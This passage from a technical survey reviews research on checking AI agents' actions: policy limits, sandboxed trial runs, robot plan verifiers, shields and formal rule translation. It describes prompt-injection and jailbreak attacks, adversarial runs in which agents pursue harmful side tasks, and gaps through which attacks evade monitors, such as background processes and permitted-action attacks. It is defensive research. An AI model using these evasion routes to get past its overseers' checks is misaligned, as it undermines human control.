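### Limiting what each task may do

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler approach that needs no changes to the agent. A policy lists the tools the current task requires and the arguments each may take, and a program blocks every other call. A language model writes the policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

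For example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the language model proposes adding the tools for reading emails and posting messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule in the policy allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

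The model that updates the policy also reads the injected text and could be fooled into adding that rule. To guard against this, Progent uses the SMT solver Z3 to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new policy allows nothing new. Any other update needs approval. Only 6% of updates in the tests did.

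With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The Z3 check had no effect in that setting, so the figures measure how well a language model writes policies. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

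Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task already requires. If the task is to buy something, text on a web page can still lead the agent to choose the attacker's product.

### Running the command in a disposable copy

FIDES, CaMeL and Progent all rely on tools whose effects are known in advance. Rice's theorem rules out an exact prediction of what an arbitrary script will do, and simply running the script to find out might do the damage. Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, runs it in a disposable copy of the machine's files. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe the process:

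1. Tether runs the command on top of a temporary layer. The command can read the real files, but all its changes go into the layer.
2. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open, read, write or send something. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
3. Tether translates the system calls into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
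4. A monitor written in Lean checks each abstract action against the policy and updates the labels on files.
5. If the monitor allows every action, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards a held network request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far.

The translation is an over-approximation. If a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Tether treats this as copying `a.txt` to `b.txt`, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

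In the main example, an agent may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, but must not upload it to GitHub. It may upload a status report, `report.txt`. The inventory is initially labeled Sensitive and the report Public, and the policy allows an upload only if the file's label is Public.

| Step | Command | Abstract action | Label of the report afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Public | Allowed |
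| 2 | Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3 | Upload the report | upload(report, GitHub) | Sensitive | Refused |

Steps 1 and 3 are identical commands. A checker that looks at each command by itself, as the commercial policy tools Cedar and OpenShell do, has to give both the same verdict. Tether can distinguish them because the copy in step 2 carried the label. The same rule works if the agent first copies the inventory through ten temporary files, since each copy passes the label on.

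Tether also keeps a label T for everything the agent has seen. When a command displays a file r with label σ(r), T becomes T ⊔ σ(r). If the agent then types something into a new file, that file gets the label T, because the agent might be writing down what it read. The full upload rule checks T as well as the file's own label. An agent that has displayed the inventory therefore can't upload even an unrelated public file to GitHub.

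Because the policy is written in Lean, Sistla and colleagues were able to prove seven facts about it for runs of any length, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation from system calls. To test that part, the developers generated random chains of file operations and compared the labels with the correct ones. They also had an AI agent attack the system on ten tasks. The first version failed to stop 40% of the attacks, partly because it overlooked hard links, which give one file two names. After two rounds of repairs, no attack succeeded.

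### What the tests of Tether covered

The tests replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has software-engineering tasks in imitations of live services. In the adversarial runs, an agent did its main task and a harmful side task. The table compares Tether with the LLM judge from Claude Code's auto mode, running on Claude Sonnet 5. The judge appears twice, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

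| Benchmark | Checker | Adversarial runs caught | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Judge, default rules | 173 (86.9%) | 77 (35.3%) |
| | Judge, Tether's policy | 164 (82.4%) | 32 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Judge, default rules | 142 (97.9%) | 78 (5.7%) |
| | Judge, Tether's policy | 143 (98.6%) | 23 (1.7%) |

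Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected system files, such as a change to the password file during a software installation. Another 17 came from commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent doesn't need them. The other seven involved hosts that the task had not declared.

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action and had a model of what it did. Sistla and colleagues dropped runs that they could not replay, for instance because they could not imitate an outside service. They then sorted other runs that Tether could not fully check:

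| Reason | MonitoringBenchHonest | LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the meaning of the content | 28.2% | 22.1% |
| The run uses background processes or databases | 36.3% | 71.5% |

They give no counts for these, and it isn't clear whether the percentages refer to all the runs they could replay or only to those outside the main test. If the percentages refer to all the runs they could replay, the main test covered at most about 35% of those runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% on LinuxArena.

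Tether can detect when a background process starts or a database connection opens, and a stricter policy can block both. Blocking them stops the attacks, but it would also stop legitimate work on any application that needs its database.

The runs in the first row are harder to handle. If an agent is asked to edit a program and adds a security hole to a file it is allowed to edit, every system call it makes is legitimate. No rule about files and networks can distinguish this from ordinary work, so someone has to judge the code. The 100% is also less impressive because it excludes these runs, whose attacks break no rule that Tether can express.

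The developers also used runs from the benchmarks to refine the policy, so recall may be lower and false alarms more common on new tasks. Because the tests used recorded runs, they can't show whether an agent would have recovered from a refusal and finished its work.

A language model can judge meaning, but it may not prevent much harm. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested models that approve or reject an agent's clicks and keystrokes on an ordinary desktop. The best one judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly. In 45 complete tasks with a hidden hazard, such as a file that the agent might overwrite, it reduced the number that the agent completed unsafely from 17 (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%). The number completed safely didn't rise.

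### Between the check and the action

A validator's verdict describes the world at the moment of the check, so it is out of date if something changes before the agent acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. For example, an agent checks that a configuration file is harmless, an attacker replaces the file, and the agent then loads the replacement.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) presents a benchmark of 66 tasks for studying agents when data can change between being checked and being used. It tests rewriting the prompts, monitoring the checked data for changes, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the use. Together, these defenses reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%.

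Commercial agents have had such gaps too. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111. The program asked users whether they trusted a project's folder, but it could run code from the folder before they answered.

The most reliable remedy is to use exactly what was checked. Tether does this for files by committing the changes from the trial run it checked. If it discarded them and ran the command again, a script that depended on the time or a random number could behave well in the trial and badly afterwards. A smaller gap remains, because if another program edits the same file during the trial, Tether may commit a result computed from an old version.

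### What a trial run cannot undo or observe

Undoing changes to files is largely a solved problem. Rashidi's review includes one sandbox that rolled back every change in its developers' tests and another that can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. But a rollback can undo only changes made inside the sandbox.

A network request is the clearest case. Suppose a script orders a part from a supplier and then tries to edit a protected file. The proxy holds the order, finds no problem with the script's actions so far, and forwards it. When the monitor then refuses the edit, Tether can discard the file changes, but the supplier already has the order. Holding the order until the script finishes doesn't work if the script needs the supplier's reply, as with the email in Ligatti and colleagues' example. In that case, the trial run gives no more protection than checking each action.

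Other effects are hard to detect. Tether's tracing ends when the main command exits, so it can't follow a background process that keeps running. It can detect that a program contacted a database but not which records the query moved. It can't trace data that programs exchange through shared memory, without the usual read and write calls, so it has to block that route. Most web traffic is encrypted, and the current version can decrypt it only for the imitation services used in the tests. For a real website, Tether can identify the host the request is going to and the files the program has read, but not the requested action.

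## Experiments with robots, vehicles and simulators

A robot cannot undo a collision the way Tether can discard a script's file changes, so a validator for physical actions has to check them before anything moves. It also has to rely on sensors and maps that may be wrong. Blocking an action can itself cause harm, because a moving car keeps moving when the validator blocks its next command, whereas a blocked bank transfer just leaves the balance unchanged.

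### Steps that cannot work

The simplest checks for robots test preconditions, as VAL does for puzzle plans. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes one for AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. It is a Python program of about 250 lines that tracks where the robot has gone, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Before each step, the program checks the rule for that action. For example, the robot can pick something up only if it has found an object and its hand is empty, and it can put something into a container only if the container is open. If the language model plans to take a potato from a closed fridge, the program blocks the step and returns the reason, and the model rewrites only the remaining steps of the current sub-goal.

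Across four open models and 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that would have broken a precondition. Bui and colleagues measured the benefit by the share of steps that the simulator accepted, which the gate does not decide. That share rose by 10.7 percentage points for a planner with no other structure or checks. It rose by between 1.6 and 8.1 points for three planners with more elaborate designs, but none of these gains was statistically significant, so the abstract's statement that the gate helped every planner tested is too strong.

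The gate also does not make a plan achieve its goal. On VirtualHome, a separate household benchmark, it raised the executability of two small models' plans by nearly four points and lowered that of a 14-billion-parameter model's plans by 1.5 points, but it did not change how often the plans were correct.

Bui and colleagues call the blocked actions unsafe, but their rules check only whether an action can work. A plan to microwave a metal pot would pass, as long as the robot opened the door first.

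### Hazards and missing facts

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, built a verifier that checks plans for hazards like the metal pot. Its rules form an ontology, a formal catalogue of kinds of things, their properties and how they relate. The verifier simulates the plan in a symbolic copy of the home and searches for a state that a safety rule forbids. If the pot is metal and the microwave containing it is on, a rule about sparks marks the plan as unsafe. The language model then gets this chain of reasoning and revises the plan.

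The verifier can also return "unknown". PDDL normally treats any fact missing from the state as false, so if nobody has recorded that the pot is metal, a PDDL checker treats it as non-metal and passes the plan. In this case, Wu and colleagues' verifier prompts the user instead.

They tested it on household tasks from SafeAgentBench, some of them dangerous. The table gives the results in percent.

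| Setup | Hazardous plans | Goals achieved | Safe tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 11.9 | 56.8 | 16.5 |
| Verifier that only rejects | 0.0 | 63.4 | 33.0 |
| Verifier that explains | 0.0 | 77.3 | 20.2 |
| Same, with only the hand-written rules | 1.0 | 70.4 | 23.7 |
| Same, with only the rules drafted from safety documents | 11.0 | 57.8 | 15.5 |

Explanations helped the model repair its plans instead of giving up. The results also depended heavily on the rules, since the same verifier with a different set prevented almost no hazards (last row). Even the full system failed to refuse 12.1% of the inherently unsafe tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a hazard rate of zero unless its plans for those tasks were harmless.

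The zero also depended on scene descriptions that people had checked by hand. Wu and colleagues' system for describing scenes from images was 76.3% accurate and took nearly three minutes per scene. When they added contradictions to the descriptions, such as an object that was both plastic and metal, the verifier always stopped and returned a question. But if the image system labels a metal pot as plastic, the description contains no contradiction, and the plan passes.

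### A temporal-logic check on a robot's plan

RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, checks plans against rules that depend on the robot's surroundings. Its designers write general rules, such as "do not harm others". A separate language model, which never reads the user's messages, combines them with the robot's current map and writes formulas in temporal logic. If the robot should stay out of region 1, the formula is

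G(!goto(region_1))

G means "at every step" and ! means "not". A program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one command at a time. This one has two states, "fine" and "violated". It starts in "fine" and stays there until it reads `goto(region_1)`, which moves it permanently to "violated".

Suppose the plan is `goto(region_2)`, then `goto(region_1)`. The automaton is in "fine" after the first command and "violated" after the second, so RoboGuard rejects the plan and uses behaviour that satisfies the formula instead. If there are several rules, RoboGuard joins their formulas with "and", and the plan must satisfy them all. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposes.

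RoboGuard was tested with 70 harmful requests, each in three kinds of simulated environment. With the strongest jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training), the unguarded robot's planner complied in 92.3% of trials. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker could read the guard's internal state. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. In a smaller test on a real wheeled robot, the rate fell from 100% to 0%.

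Because the automaton enforces its formulas exactly, the failures came from missing or wrong formulas. Some tasks, for example, required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of environments, 4.3% of attacks succeeded, rising to 12.8% when the model wrote formulas without first reasoning step by step.

The formula also restricts only the robot's commands. The `goto` command finds its own route, so G(!goto(region_1)) does not appear to stop the robot from driving through region 1 on its way to region 2. RoboGuard's formulas also depend on what is on the map. In one test, the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot had mapped a person, RoboGuard added a formula that kept it away from them.

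Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe in *SafeInferCom* a system that checks a robot's draft plans while the language model is still reasoning, because models sometimes find a valid plan and then replace it with an invalid one. When a draft passes, the system stops the model and keeps that plan. The researchers acknowledge that the plan is guaranteed to be valid only relative to the formal task description. The guarantee doesn't cover a misread task, an omission from the symbolic model, or a failure of perception or movement.

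### Shields

RoboGuard can reject a plan before the robot moves, but a monitor that watches a moving machine has less time to intervene. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car breaks no rule until it goes over the edge, but the last chance to brake comes well before that. The paper's shield therefore permits an action only if safety can still be maintained afterwards.

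They treat control as a game against the environment. The controller chooses actions, and the environment may respond in any way the world model allows. The winning region W contains every state from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. To find W, a program starts with all the states that satisfy the specification. It removes any state in which every action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. With M(s, a) again standing for the states that the model allows after action a in state s, the shield permits a exactly when

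M(s, a) ⊆ W

Their main example is a water tank that must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds.

Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before anyone can close it again. At 93 litres, the level can reach 99 at most, so the shield permits opening. At 94, it could reach 100, so the shield forbids opening. The tank can lose up to 3 litres after the valve closes, so the shield permits closing only at 4 litres or more. A monitor that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since the level would be at most 97 after that second, but the tank could overflow two seconds later.

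A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or let it choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Every state in W has at least one permitted action, so the shield never leaves the agent without a safe move. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if, in some world consistent with the model, the agent could no longer guarantee avoiding a violation after taking it.

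If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 3 litres a second, the shield no longer guarantees anything. Computing W also gets harder as the number of states grows, and even this tank produces a game with 602 states. It helps that the model needs to include only what matters for safety, but a robot arm with many joints and continuous movements is much harder to describe this way.

### Switching to a backup controller

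An alternative is to prove that one simple controller is safe and keep it as a backup. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this design, known as Simplex, in the 1990s. Normally, a complex controller that nobody can verify runs the machine. A monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe after the complex controller's next action. If not, the backup takes over.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a cliff. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor checks it every half-second. The backup controller applies the brakes. If the agent accelerates as hard as possible until the next check, the car covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second. Braking then takes another 12.1 metres (11² ÷ 10). The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes now if the cliff is less than 17.35 metres away. The car needs only 10 metres to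 stop from its present speed, but a monitor that waited until the cliff was that close could brake too late.

Let R be the set of states from which the backup keeps the machine safe. The agent stays in control as long as M(s, a) ⊆ R. Since the backup is only one possible strategy, R is usually smaller than W, and Simplex may intervene when a shield would not. But engineers have to analyse only the backup, which can be as simple as full braking.

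This approach suits language models well because the proof needs no assumptions about how the agent chooses its actions, though it needs a backup that is safe in every situation the machine may enter. Braking works for a car on an empty road, but a surgical robot halfway through a cut has no obvious equivalent.

### Warnings based on probability

Sometimes nobody can list everything the environment might do, or the list is so long that a shield would forbid almost everything. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk instead. It gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Using recorded runs, the system counts how often the robot moves from one abstract state to another, such as from "stove on, robot in kitchen" to "stove on, robot away". It uses these frequencies to build a Markov chain, a model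 in which the next state depends only on the present one.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the chain produces a warning. Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, it turns off the stove 90% of the time and leaves 10% of the time. Once away, it returns in time 60% of the time and stays away too long 40% of the time. Let k and a be the probabilities of an eventual violation from the kitchen and from elsewhere. Then

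k = 0.1a and a = 0.4 + 0.6k

which gives k ≈ 0.04 and a ≈ 0.43. The chance of staying safe is therefore 96% in the kitchen and 57% elsewhere. ProbGuard intervenes when this chance falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it would warn the robot as soon as it left the kitchen. With θ = 0.5, it would not warn it at all.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The monitor could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

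| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and continue | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent worked better than stopping it at θ = 0.3 or 0.5, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

ProbGuard was also tested on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. It gave a warning before every violation. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but at that threshold (θ = 0.7) ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms are useless as warnings. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest of these leaves no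 time to react, and the warning in one of the two collision scenarios came only a third of a second ahead.

The probabilities are themselves estimates, which Wang, Wei and colleagues based on 30 recorded runs. They calculate that 95% confidence that an estimate is within 0.1 of the true value would require, depending on the task, 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for household tasks, where they use a stricter form of guarantee. The calculation also assumes that the abstract states capture everything relevant about the past, and changing the model or instructions could make the old frequencies wrong.

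### What a simulation run shows

A simulator lets a validator check movements and flows that are hard to capture in symbolic rules. A single run can establish whether a plan works within the model only if the simulated machine is deterministic and its starting state is exact.

A simulation run can approve an unsafe plan, as the water tank example shows. Suppose the agent wants to open the valve at 95 litres, which the shield forbids. A simulator using average flows adds 1.5 litres and removes 0.5 each second, so the tank holds 98 litres after three seconds and the plan passes. In the worst case, the tank would hold 101 litres, which is over its limit.

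Choosing the flows at random improves the check but doesn't make it sound. If each second's inflow and outflow are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely, the level reaches 100 litres in one run out of 720. A validator that tries 100 random runs would miss the problem 87% of the time.

By the 3/n rule, it takes about three million simulated runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million runs. Even then, the result applies only to the conditions the simulator sampled. For example, if the water pressure in the real building is always high, overflows will be more common there than in the simulation.

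Detailed physics simulations are also slow. *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulator with a symbolic engine that takes milliseconds, because training its model required checking huge numbers of household plans. The engine records any illegal step as an error and keeps going. A plan that puts a candle into a closed basket may therefore count as meeting the goal, but the recorded error makes it fail the strict test. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model passed the strict test on 97.3% of tasks. Because the same engine provided the training signal and the final score, this result shows only that the model learned the engine's rules. A robot might still be unable to carry out the plans, since the engine does not model grip or balance.

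### Testing commands on a simulated power grid

Simulation is a good way to check commands to a power grid because engineers already have equations for how power flows through it. In TwinGridShield, an agent can propose only four kinds of command: change a generator's output, disconnect a line, cut off some customers, or do nothing. Before releasing a command, a program calculates the power flows that would result. It then checks that the grid stays connected and that lines, generators and power cuts stay within their limits. If the command fails a check, the program leaves the grid unchanged and hands the decision to a human operator or a certified controller, much like the switch in Simplex.

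For example, suppose two identical lines each carry 60 megawatts (MW) to a town, and each is rated at 130 MW. An agent reads a forged work order and asks to disconnect one of them. The program calculates that the other line would carry 120 MW and releases the command. If the lines were rated at 110 MW, it would block the command.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested this on a standard model grid with 14 connection points. A random generator proposed the commands instead of a language model, so the results measure how well the gate works, not how often an agent would go wrong. In 500 trials meant to imitate an attack, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands. A check of the command's format let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. But Rafy used TwinGridShield's own equations and limits to decide which commands counted as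 unsafe, so this shows only that the program works as intended.

In the more informative test, the "real" grid differed from the gate's model. The table gives the percentage of unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Size of the error | Customers' demand mismeasured | Line ratings overstated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Up to 10% | 4.0 | 16.9 |
| Up to 20% | 5.6 | 30.1 |

Errors in measured demand go in both directions and partly cancel out, but every line's rating was overstated by the full 5%, 10% or 20%. If the 130 MW lines can carry only 104 MW, the command the gate released in the example overloads the remaining line.

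Over-approximation would deal with this error. If ratings may be up to 20% too high, the gate can check every flow against 80% of the listed rating, though it would then refuse some safe commands. Rafy recommends such margins but did not test them. The calculation also leaves out voltage and cascading failures. Unlike a shield, the gate checks only the state right after each command.

Other systems use simulations of industrial plants in a similar way. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tries commands on a copy of a grid and restores the copy if they don't help. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), a simulation tests an agent's control actions while the process runs, and the agent tries again if they fail. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) has a language model propose fixes for faults and applies them to the plant only if they pass in a simulation.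 That plant was itself a simulation, so the test could not reveal any problem that both simulations left out.

### World models that the agent writes

Rafy's test shows what would happen if the model were wrong by a chosen amount. Measuring how wrong a model is requires comparing its predictions with what actually happens. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, builds this comparison into the agent's work. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules as it plays.

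The agent writes its model of the game as a Python program. A verifier replays all earlier moves and checks that the program reproduces what the agent saw. The agent then uses the model to search for a plan and passes it to an executor, which simulates the moves and makes them in the real game. After each move, the executor compares the predicted screen with the real one. If they differ, the executor stops, and the agent has to fix its model before continuing.

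The agent completely solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 with GPT-5.4. These scores reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the comparison contributed. The agent could also bypass the executor by sending moves directly to the game, since only its instructions prohibited this.

A learned model can reproduce every past observation and still be wrong about the next one. Suppose an agent learns the water tank's behaviour during a week when the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second. Its model fits all the data and predicts that opening the valve at 95 litres will raise the level to at most 99.5. The agent opens the valve, but 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out. After one second the level is 97, above the model's maximum of 96.5, so the comparison detects the error. But the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank overflows.

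## Audits of the written rules and of the checking software

A sound validator can still approve a harmful plan if the rule it enforces is wrong or if its own code has a bug. Most of the experiments so far assumed that the rules and the code were correct, although Soteria's developers had to fix some of their rules. Other researchers have measured how often language models write the wrong rule and have counted the bugs in checking software.

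### Rules that parse but mean something else

Turning a company's policy into formulas by hand takes time and training. In auto-formalization, a language model does the translation. A program can easily test whether the result obeys the grammar of the formal language, but testing whether it means what the rule's author intended is much harder.

Suppose the rule is that the account must never fall below 40, and the model writes b > 40 instead of b ≥ 40. The formula still parses, and both versions reject a plan that takes the balance down to 10 and accept one that never takes it below 70. Their results differ only for a plan whose lowest balance is exactly 40. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies errors that the solver's verdict can't reveal because the wrong formula and the right one get the same verdict. It trains a language model to estimate whether a formula matches the text, but that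 estimate isn't guaranteed to be correct either.

*Planetarium* (2024) tested translations of planning problems into PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% were valid and looked correct, but only 24.8% described the right problem.

Newer models do far better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark, with up to two rounds of repair. The table shows the percentage of translations with the correct meaning.

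| Model | No example in the prompt | One example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

Dantas and colleagues call specification the field's bottleneck and cite success rates of 24.8% to 34.2% on this benchmark. Those rates no longer describe the best models. But the benchmark is also easier to formalize than company policies. It covers only three puzzle domains, and its descriptions stay close to the formal version. It also comes with the actions already written in PDDL, so the model only has to list the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

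Rosa and colleagues also tried 60 problems with quantities or durations. Of GPT-5.5's translations, 98.3% passed every automatic check, including an LLM judge, but only 6.7% matched the reference version. For Opus 4.7, the figures were 93.3% and 25.0%. A mismatch doesn't mean a translation is wrong, because the same problem can have several correct descriptions. On the easier benchmark, all of Opus 4.7's translations were correct in meaning, but only 76.7% matched the reference. It is therefore unknown how many of the harder translations were correct.

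The LLM judge was little help in determining whether translations were faithful. People who checked 24 outputs by hand agreed with it on 13. The judge had accepted three of the seven translations they found unfaithful and rejected eight of the 17 they found faithful.

Some mistakes in a specification are easy to notice because they leave the planner unable to find a plan. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 76.3% of the specifications written by a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, parsed, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those. In one delivery problem, the translation left out the road between two places, so the planner found no route and the error was obvious. If a model instead invents a road, the planner will return a plan that uses it, and VAL will confirm that the plan is valid. Mistakes that make a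 task look easier than it is are therefore both the dangerous ones and the ones that go undetected.

### An exception in another part of the document

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), an Amazon service that checks a chatbot's statements, such as "you can get a refund", against a company's policy. ARc doesn't check actions, but a validator that checked refunds before an agent issued them would need the same rules.

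A language model translates the policy document into a set of rules, M. For each statement, language models then extract the facts of the case, P, and the conclusion, C. An SMT solver tests whether C follows from M and P (M ∧ P ⊨ C).

One of the policies was Ryanair's. Near the beginning, it rules out a refund for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. A later passage lists special circumstances in which these passengers can get a refund after all, such as being denied boarding. ARc's first translation contained these two rules, here in simplified notation:

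```
flight_operated ∧ ¬travelled ⇒ ¬refund
denied_boarding ⇒ refund
```

Each rule is a fair translation of its own sentence. Now take a passenger whom the airline turned away from a flight that then left. The first rule denies the refund and the second grants it, so no possible situation fits both. The first rule should have been

```
flight_operated ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬special_circumstance ⇒ ¬refund
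```

With this contradiction in the rules, a solver that checked only whether an answer follows from the rules and the facts would accept both "refund" and "no refund", because any statement follows logically from contradictory ones. ARc avoids this by first testing whether the facts are possible under the rules. Here it returned "Impossible" and identified the two conflicting rules, so a person could repair them.

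ARc caught the mistake only because the model had translated the exception as a separate rule. If the model had skipped that passage, the solver would have proved from the first rule alone that the passenger gets nothing. The proof would have been correct, and nobody could have told it apart from a proof based on the right rules. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

### Comparing several translations

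A solver can compare two formulas by searching for a case that satisfies only one of them. For b > 40 and b ≥ 40, it finds b = 40, and a person can then decide which formula is right. This search is a much stronger test than comparing verdicts on a few plans.

ARc has three language models translate each statement it checks, and by default approves the statement only if all three translations support the same claim. An and colleagues tested this on 563 questions and answers about policy documents, three times each. They started from 59 documents and made the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition. Nobody had reviewed the translated policies. Of the 1,689 decisions, 1,131 were about correct answers and 558 about answers that ARc should not approve.

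| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
| ARc, all three agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| LLM judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| LLM judge, all three runs agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |

An and colleagues report that ARc's "soundness" exceeds 99%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so ten errors in 1,689 decisions give 99.4%. This is an error rate, not soundness in the sense used here, and they acknowledge that a system can raise it by refusing more often. Someone who acts on ARc's approvals would care more about the share of approvals that were wrong, which was about one in 18 (last column).

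Requiring agreement removed 17 wrongful approvals and 148 correct ones. Wrongful approvals fell mostly because fewer answers were approved. The LLM judge was wrong in a slightly larger share of its approvals, but it approved more than twice as many correct answers.

If the three translations had gone wrong independently, requiring agreement would have removed nearly all the errors. Ten remained, so the translations must often have shared a mistake or inherited one from the translated policy. An ambiguous sentence can mislead all three models in the same way. ARc also repeats only the translation of the statement, not that of the policy. If the policy's translation lacks an exception, three correct translations of the statement still lead to the wrong verdict.

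### Test scenarios and human review

ARc can also generate test cases for the policy itself. The solver finds combinations of facts that the rules treat differently, and a person judges whether each outcome is what the company wants. This catches errors in the scenarios that someone examines. However, the solver can build scenarios only from the variables in the translation, so if there is no variable for denied boarding, no scenario will include it.

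The most direct remedy is to read every rule next to its source text. ARc uses fixed templates to show each rule in English, so no language model can add to it. But clause-by-clause review has trouble catching the Ryanair mistake, because each rule matches its clause and the error lies in how two distant clauses interact. The review also becomes exhausting when there are many rules, and one 274-page document produced 1,467.

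People seem to check written rules more accurately when they can see what the rules allow. In a user study in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), participants reviewed changes to rules about who may use cloud systems. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy rose from 39% to 93% when they had a tool that computes which requests the rules allow and describes them in readable form.

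An and colleagues combined these methods for Ryanair's policy, and the work took a person several hours. Before the review, ARc approved 11 of 44 correct statements and two of 18 wrong ones. Afterwards, it approved 20 of the correct statements and none of the wrong ones. The test was small, and the reviewers had already used some of its cases during the repair. By the 3/n rule, no errors in 18 cases is still compatible with an error rate of about one in six.

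Some problems came from ambiguity in the written rules rather than from errors in translating them. Ryanair offers a possible refund for a delay of five hours or more, but the text doesn't make clear whether that includes passengers who waited and then flew, so no formula is correct until the airline decides.

### Turning an agent's instructions into Cedar policies

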